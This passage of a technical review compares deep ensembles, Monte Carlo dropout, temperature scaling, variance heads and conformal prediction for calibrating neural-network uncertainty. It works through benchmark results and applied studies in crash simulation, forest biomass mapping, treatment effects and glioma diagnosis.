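| Classifier | Accuracy | Calibration error | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 70.8% | 0.098 | 1.17 |
| Single network, scaled | 70.8% | 0.021 | 1.07 |
| Ensemble, unscaled | 78.4% | 0.059 | 0.782 |
| Ensemble of scaled networks | 78.4% | 0.132 | 0.859 |
| Ensemble, scaled after averaging | 78.4% | 0.034 | 0.770 |

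Before scaling, the ensemble is better than the single network on every measure. After scaling, the single network has the lower calibration error, even when the ensemble is scaled in the right order. The ensemble's lead in NLL shrinks by about a quarter, from 0.39 to 0.30. The rest remains because the ensemble is more accurate, and temperature scaling cannot make the single network more accurate.

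Ensemble members can also be calibrated or underconfident without scaling. Mixup blends pairs of training images and their labels, and tends to make networks underconfident. When networks were trained with mixup on only 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using 15 networks instead of one improved the Brier score from 0.464 to 0.432 but raised the calibration error from 0.073 to 0.139. Scaling after averaging reduced the calibration error to 0.032. Rahaman and Thiery found the same problem with dropout on CIFAR-100, where averaging the predictions of networks trained with mixup raised the calibration error from 0.049 to 0.091.

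### Regression rankings after variance scaling and conformal prediction

In regression, recalibration can reverse a ranking. Suppose half of all days are calm, with wind forecast errors that have a standard deviation of 1, and half are stormy, with a standard deviation of 3. A direct method predicts standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.3, which distinguish stormy days from calm ones but are ten times too small. A dropout network with a constant noise variance and negligible spread predicts 2.24 every day, which is the correct standard deviation over all days. The table shows the results with a large held-out set.

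| Measure | Direct method | Dropout with constant noise |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of 90% intervals, before | 13% | 89% |
| NLL, before | 49.2 | 2.22 |
| NLL, after variance scaling | 1.97 | 2.22 |
| Average width of conformal 90% intervals | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Conformal coverage, calm days | 90% | nearly 100% |
| Conformal coverage, stormy days | 90% | 80% |

Before recalibration, the dropout network looks much better. Afterwards, the direct method has lower NLL and narrower intervals, which are equally reliable in calm and stormy weather. Multiplying the direct method's variances by 100 was enough to correct them. A single multiplier can't correct the dropout network's variances, because it scales them all equally and they don't distinguish stormy days from calm ones.

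The example deliberately favours the direct method, because its variances are in the right order and wrong only in size. Conformal prediction gives all methods about the same average coverage, so after correction they have to be compared on the width of their intervals and their coverage in different conditions. The single variance networks in Zhan and colleagues' companion paper had low coverage, so they needed correction, but we can't tell from this how they would have ranked afterwards.

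Like an ensemble of classifiers, an ensemble of variance networks can be underconfident even when each member's variance is right, because the pooled variance can be too large. Scaling each member separately can leave the ensemble underconfident, whereas scaling the pooled variance corrects its overall size.

### Recalibration under distribution shift

A temperature fitted on ordinary data suits similar data, but it stays fixed when the inputs change and the network should be less confident. In Ovadia and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, scaling reduced the single network's median calibration error from 0.127 to 0.049, but the upper quartile was still 0.180, compared with 0.110 for an unscaled ensemble. On the advertising data, scaling slightly worsened the median Brier score, from 0.385 to 0.391.

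An ensemble has an advantage here because its members can disagree more on unfamiliar inputs. Scaling and ensembling can also be combined effectively. Rahaman and Thiery trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with mixup and tested on images with added noise. The calibration error was 0.066 for single networks, 0.151 for the plain ensemble and 0.017 for an ensemble scaled after averaging. This test used only one kind of distortion, and Ovadia and colleagues scaled only the single network, so neither study shows how a scaled ensemble would have done across all 80 versions in Ovadia and colleagues' benchmark.

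Gillis and Trappenberg also cite Kumar and colleagues (2022), who found that calibrating the members before combining them helped under distribution shift. Averaging before calibrating is therefore a good rule when the held-out data resemble the data in use, but not necessarily otherwise.

### Rankings in 2026

Gillis and Trappenberg's 2026 survey still describes deep ensembles as the de facto gold standard, based on 2019 benchmarks by Ovadia et al. and Gustafsson et al., but notes that their advantage narrows once the ensemble members are properly calibrated. It also reports that SNGP, a single network with an approximate Gaussian process as its last layer, matches an ensemble's calibration and detection of unfamiliar inputs while using close to the computation of one forward pass.

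*VOLTA* (Ray and Srivastava, 2026), a newer benchmark, compares ten methods with its own classifier, which assigns an image to the nearest of several learned prototypes and then applies temperature scaling. On CIFAR-10, it reports a calibration error of 0.010 for this classifier and between 0.044 and 0.102 for the others. The ten methods include Monte Carlo dropout and temperature scaling but not a deep ensemble of separately trained networks, so the benchmark does not settle how the methods in this report rank.

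The calibration errors of the other methods also look high. They were at least 0.044 on CIFAR-10, while temperature scaling alone brought Rahaman and Thiery's single networks to 0.021 on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset. This suggests that the other methods could have done better. Ray and Srivastava report a highest accuracy of 86.4%, while ordinary training reached 91.9% on the same dataset in Shen and colleagues' experiments. Benchmarks in papers that introduce a new method often have this weakness, because researchers know their own method better than its rivals.

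### Unequal tuning, few repeats and missing variance heads

Tuning complicates benchmark comparisons even when the researchers are not promoting a method. Ovadia and colleagues used an automated search to choose the settings for most datasets, but not for ImageNet. To make Bayes by backprop work on CIFAR-10, they removed batch normalisation, changed the activation function and applied the method to only some of the layers, so its results reflect a different network as well as a different method. Gustafsson and colleagues used a dropout rate of 0.5 for both driving tasks and placed the dropout layers much as earlier researchers had. They acknowledge that careful tuning might close the gap to ensembles on individual tasks.

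Mucsányi and colleagues tuned every method, but they also tried up to 14 ways of turning a set of predictions into one uncertainty value and kept the best. This choice wasn't available for methods that produce only one value. Ashukha and colleagues separately object to scores for telling right answers from wrong ones. Each classifier makes different mistakes, so the detection problem differs between classifiers and may be easier for a less accurate one. Consistent with this, Mucsányi and colleagues found that two methods that excelled at this task lost their lead in comparisons at similar accuracy.

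Few benchmarks repeat the training often enough to measure how much the results vary. If one run in 50 fails badly, as happened to Bayes by backprop in Zhan and colleagues' experiments, there is a 94% chance that three runs will include no such failure. Repeats can also share most of their networks. Gustafsson and colleagues trained 33 depth networks and drew four different sets of 32 from them to measure how much the results for M = 32 vary. Any two of these sets share 31 networks, so they were bound to give almost the same result.

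The most important gap for choosing between direct and implicit methods is that classification benchmarks do not test a variance head. Even a single classifier already models the noise in the labels, and dropout or an ensemble only adds to that. Classification also avoids the loss that causes variances to collapse and badly fitted points to lose influence. Gustafsson and colleagues' depth task includes variance heads, but both the ensembles and the dropout networks had them, so it compares two ways of adding spread to a direct method and does not show how either would perform against dropout without a variance head.

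## Applied studies in engineering, medicine and environmental science

Applied studies usually compare these methods on one task, with one dataset and one network design. Such a comparison can reveal a failure and its cause, but it can't show that the better method would also perform better elsewhere. Some studies train a method only once, so part of the difference between methods may be due to chance. An advantage of the applied studies over the large benchmarks is that several involve regression, where a variance head can matter.

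### Crash simulations and a shared error

Sudeep Chavare's *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* tests networks that replace a slow physical simulation. Chavare simulated a steel bumper beam hitting a barrier 90 times, varying only the thickness of its two components, then trained the networks on 85 of these simulations and tested them on the other five. The study compares ten separately trained networks with one dropout network, which learned its dropout rates as in Concrete Dropout. Both methods gave a band of two standard deviations around the predicted movement of one point on the beam.

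| Measure | Ensemble of ten | Dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 2.89% | 4.50% |
| Coverage of the bands | 42.2% | 100% |
| Average width of the bands | 7.65 mm | 13.75 mm |
| Training runs | 10 | 1 |

For a normal distribution, a band of two standard deviations either side of the mean should cover about 95% of outcomes. The ensemble's bands were therefore far too narrow, and the dropout bands were too wide, although Chavare calls them well calibrated. How much too wide cannot be determined from coverage of 100%. The 100% figure also rests on very little evidence, because it counts 101 moments in each of five crashes, and neighbouring moments of one crash are almost the same observation.

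The two error figures measure slightly different things. The 2.89% is the average error of the ten individual networks, and the error of their averaged prediction cannot be higher and is probably lower. The 4.50% is the error of the dropout network with dropout switched off.

Neither method had a variance head, so the ensemble's bands measured only disagreement among its networks. Nine of the ten networks had errors between 2.45% and 2.50% and made almost the same predictions. On two test crashes the bands were only 2.4 and 3.7 mm wide, and the true movement lay outside them about 95% of the time.

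The tenth network trained badly and had an error of 6.69%. On the other three crashes, its predictions widened the bands to between 10 and 11 mm, which raised coverage to about 66%. If nine networks agree and the tenth differs by 9 mm, the standard deviation is 2.7 mm and the band is 10.8 mm wide, so one failed network could account for almost the whole width. An ensemble of five drawn at random from these ten would include the failed network half the time, and its calibration would depend largely on whether it did.

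Variance heads might have corrected much of this. The nine good networks had a training error of about 2.2%, close to their error on new crashes, so a variance head trained on the NLL, like Nix and Weigend's on the laser data, would have learned the size of those errors even though all nine networks shared them.

The dropout bands covered every outcome but were not wider for the crashes that were harder to predict. In three of the test crashes, one component was thicker than the stated upper limit of 2.6 mm, unless the paper has swapped the labels of the two components. The dropout network's error averaged 5.1% on these three and 3.6% on the other two, yet its bands were slightly narrower on the three (14.0 mm against 14.4 mm).

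Learning the dropout rates did not remove all the tuning either. Chavare set the weight of Concrete Dropout's entropy term to 0.001 by hand. The learned rates ended between 0.08 and 0.14, not far from their starting value of 0.10.

### What variance heads add to a forest map

NASA's GEDI laser instrument measures forests from orbit, but only at scattered spots, so a complete map of biomass (the mass of living vegetation) needs predictions for the areas in between. Young and Keshav (2026), in *Calibrated Uncertainty for Wall-to-Wall Biomass Mapping with Neural Processes*, compared methods on about 144,000 of these measurements from Guaviare, a forested region of Colombia. Because neighbouring spots resemble each other, they left a gap between training and test areas. They repeated the experiment ten times.

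The study compared two kinds of ensemble, each with five networks. In one, the networks minimised squared error and the uncertainty was the spread of their predictions. In the other, each network had a variance head and minimised the NLL. The architecture, data and number of members were the same, so the comparison largely isolates the effect of direct variance prediction. The NLL also changes the predicted mean, but the means were almost equally accurate, with a typical error on a logarithmic scale of 0.204 for the NLL and 0.212 for squared error.

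| Measure | Nominal | Ensemble, NLL | Ensemble, squared error | Monte Carlo dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, one standard deviation | 68.3% | 71.4% | 41.8% | 24.1% |
| Coverage, two standard deviations | 95.4% | 90.5% | 69.8% | 52.8% |
| Coverage, three standard deviations | 99.7% | 96.5% | 82.3% | 73.1% |
| Spread of the standardised errors | 1 | 1.76 | 10.26 | 4.54 |

Variance heads raised coverage at one standard deviation by 30 percentage points, about 12 times the variation between repeats. The resulting intervals were slightly too wide at one standard deviation and too narrow at two and three. Jordahn and colleagues found the same pattern after rescaling.

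The dropout network's uncertainty estimate was the spread of 100 passes, with no term for the noise. Its coverage at one standard deviation was also between 24% and 28% in Maine, South Tyrol, Hokkaido and a second Colombian region. Within each of these regions, coverage varied by only 1 to 4 percentage points between repeats. The network's calibration was therefore consistently poor across runs and regions.

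The last row of the table reverses the order of dropout and the squared-error ensemble. It uses standardised errors, which are errors divided by the predicted standard deviation and should themselves have a standard deviation of 1. The ensemble's five predictions sometimes nearly coincide by chance, which makes the predicted standard deviation very small and the standardised error very large. This rarely happens with dropout's hundred passes. A few such points can dominate the spread of the standardised errors, but each counts only once in coverage.

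Young and Keshav recommend a different method, the attentive neural process, which has a variance head and takes nearby biomass measurements as inputs. It trained in a tenth of the time the NLL ensemble took. Its standardised errors had a spread of 0.997, and its coverage at two standard deviations was 94.1%, both better than the ensemble's. But its coverage at one standard deviation was 79.1%, further from the nominal 68.3% than the ensemble's.

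### Ranking the errors in treatment effects

An individual treatment effect is the difference between a person's outcome with a treatment and without it. Nobody observes both outcomes, so Doyle (2025), in *Localising Dropout Variance in Twin Networks*, generated data in which the true effects were known. Doyle's networks had shared layers followed by two branches, one for each outcome. Doyle compared five networks trained on squared error with Monte Carlo dropout at a rate of 0.2 and measured the rank correlation between the predicted variance and the actual error.

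| Distribution shift | Ensemble | Dropout everywhere | Dropout in shared layers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Moderate | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Mild | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.39 |

The ensemble was much better under strong shift and almost useless otherwise. Doyle suggests that this is because the five networks learned different functions where data were very sparse but nearly the same one under weaker shift, whereas dropout added variation in every case.

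The near-zero correlation means that the five networks' disagreement was barely related to the size of their error, perhaps because they shared most of that error. Convergence alone does not explain this result, because rank correlation depends only on the order of the variances and would stay the same if disagreement shrank a hundredfold at every input.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The three datasets differ in their outcome formulas as well as in the strength of the shift. Doyle gives confidence intervals for dropout but none for the ensemble. The two methods may also have measured different quantities. The ensemble gives the variance of the estimated effect, but Doyle's formula for dropout adds the variances of the two predicted outcomes and ignores their covariance. If each prediction has a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.8, their difference has a variance of 0.4, but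 Doyle's formula gives 2.

Restricting dropout to the shared layers improved the ranking under strong and moderate shift, as the last column of the table shows. In those two datasets, variation from the branches was almost unrelated to the error (correlations of −0.05 and 0.08).

Doyle also measured the calibration error of the raw dropout intervals, which was 0.104 under strong shift and 0.130 under mild shift. A conformal correction reduced these errors to 0.005 and 0.022, respectively.

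Materials researchers also use uncertainty to rank candidates, because making and testing a new material is expensive. In *Modelling magnetic material properties with uncertainty-aware neural networks*, Wager, Moustafa and colleagues (2026) combine Monte Carlo dropout with a variance head. They include the variance head because magnet datasets mix experiments, simulations and values from the literature, so the noise differs from one data point to the next.

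They compared this network with a Gaussian process and a random forest (a collection of decision trees) at predicting the Curie temperature, above which a magnet loses its magnetism. They repeated the comparison on ten random splits of the data. One of their tests, like Gustafsson and colleagues', removes the most uncertain predictions step by step. This test, and measures of calibration and sharpness, revealed differences between the methods that accuracy scores did not. They did not include a deep ensemble in the comparison.

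### Which patients need a doctor's review

A hospital might use a network's uncertainty to decide which cases a doctor should check. If the doctor has time for a fixed number of cases, only the order of the uncertainties matters. *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis* tests this approach on brain scans. Its network outlines the tumour and predicts its grade and two genetic features, IDH mutation and 1p/19q co-deletion. The network was trained on 1,466 cases and tested on 236.

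The study compares Monte Carlo dropout, an ensemble of five networks, and the same ensemble with dropout left on. The table gives the probability that a wrong answer has a higher uncertainty than a right one, which would be 0.5 if the uncertainties were random.

| Task | Ensemble | Dropout | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDH mutation | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 1p/19q co-deletion | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
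| Tumour grade | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Tumour outline | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

These results do not suggest that the choice of method would improve referrals, but the test set is small. For IDH mutation, the 95% intervals run from about 0.62 to 0.82, so a moderate difference could go unnoticed. Methods with equal scores could also refer different patients, and the study did not test whether retraining changes the order of the cases.

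The method did affect the quality of the tumour outlines. With dropout, 17% of outlines were poor, compared with 13% with the ensemble and 12% with both combined. For 236 patients, the ensemble would give about nine fewer poor outlines than dropout. This gain comes from better predictions and does not depend on how the hospital uses the uncertainty estimates.

The dropout network missed most of the tumours with 1p/19q co-deletion, which would be a more serious problem for a hospital than the choice of uncertainty method. Only 25 of the 230 labelled tumours had the co-deletion, so answering "intact" every time would be right in 89% of cases. The network was right in 90%, but its accuracy averaged over the two classes was only 56%, which implies that it found about three of the 25.

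Results on skin images are similar. *Uncertainty Identifies Difficult Samples Across Methods* (2026) compares methods including dropout, Flipout and deep ensembles on two classification tasks. The ensemble was well calibrated, with calibration errors of 0.013 and 0.019. But with every method, average uncertainty rose with the number of other models for which an image was difficult, so the methods largely identified the same images as hard.

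One reason is that a classifier's own probabilities capture most of its uncertainty. In the skin study, disagreement between the ensemble's members made up only 16% of the total uncertainty on one task and 24% on the other. In the glioma study, aleatoric uncertainty was also larger than epistemic uncertainty for all three predicted features. Dropout and ensembles differ mainly in the smaller, epistemic part. Even so, the ensemble reached 72% accuracy on the most difficult source of skin images, compared with 63% for the next-best method.

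*A Decision-Aware Evaluation Protocol for Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) compares ensembles with test-time augmentation, which averages a network's predictions over altered copies of an image. Ensembles did significantly better on two of the four datasets and significantly worse on one, with no significant difference on the other. They did worse on DRIVE, which had only 16 training images and 20 test images, and better on FIVES, which had 520 and 160. Four datasets are too few to show that the amount of data caused the difference.

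*Uncertainty-driven training for three-dimensional calibrated lung nodule classification* (2026) uses uncertainty estimates during training rather than to decide which cases to refer. The estimates come from either Monte Carlo dropout or evidential learning, in which a single pass outputs a distribution over the class probabilities. Accuracy was comparable to that of conventional training, and the study reports more reliable classifiers. It did not test ensembles, so it does not show whether they would lead to different decisions about patients.

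One chest X-ray study reports a much larger difference. Laksara and Thayasivam (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Label Thoracic Disease Diagnosis with Deep Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Quantification*, replaced Monte Carlo dropout with an ensemble after measuring a calibration error of 0.7588 for dropout. That figure probably reflects a fault in the set-up, because the model predicts whether each of 14 diseases is present, and giving every disease a probability of 50% would produce a calibration error of at most 0.5.

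### Why the studies disagree

The table compares the conditions of the four studies that tested both dropout and an ensemble in the most detail.

| Study | Noise in the outcome | Dropout rate | Score | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash simulation | None | Learned, about 0.1 | Coverage | Dropout |
| Forest biomass | Considerable | 0.2 | Coverage | Ensemble, especially with variance heads |
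| Treatment effects | Not part of the true effect | 0.2 | Ranking of errors | Ensemble under strong shift, dropout otherwise |
| Glioma | Part of the class probabilities | 0.25 | Ranking of errors | No clear difference |

The clearest conflict is between the first two rows. Without a noise term, dropout's bands of two standard deviations covered every outcome in the crash study but only 53% in the biomass study. The most likely reason is that only the biomass data are noisy. The crash simulator's output has no measurement noise, so a band only has to cover the network's own error. Biomass varies for reasons that satellite images do not show, and the GEDI measurements contain errors, but the spread of the dropout passes includes neither source of noise.

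Tuning the dropout rate would not have closed this gap. With fixed weights, the variance caused by a single mask is proportional to p/(1 − p), where p is the dropout rate. The standardised errors had a spread of 4.54, so the variance should have been about 21 times larger. Increasing it that much would require raising the dropout rate from 0.2 to about 0.84, which would leave too little of the network to predict well.

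The dropout rate matters more when the noise is already accounted for, as in classification. The glioma study tested nine rates from 0.2 to 0.6 and found the best calibration at 0.20 or 0.25, depending on the task. It appears to have chosen 0.25 using the same test patients it later used to compare the methods, which may have made dropout look slightly better than it would on new patients.

The number of training examples is a poor guide to whether ensemble members will disagree. Disagreement depends on how much the data leave undetermined, which can be little even with a small dataset if the problem is simple. The crash networks were trained on only 85 simulations, yet nine of them agreed almost perfectly, because only two thicknesses varied and the beam's response changed smoothly with them. In Zhan and colleagues' experiments, single variance networks and ensembles were still erratic with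 500 examples of a more complicated function.

The studies also evaluated the methods by different criteria. In the crash study, dropout achieved full coverage, although the average width of its bands varied only between 12.6 and 15.3 mm across the five crashes. Bands so similar in width would be of little use for ranking errors, the criterion by which the treatment-effect study compared the two methods. Either study might have favoured a different method if Chavare had scored the ranking of errors or Doyle had scored coverage.
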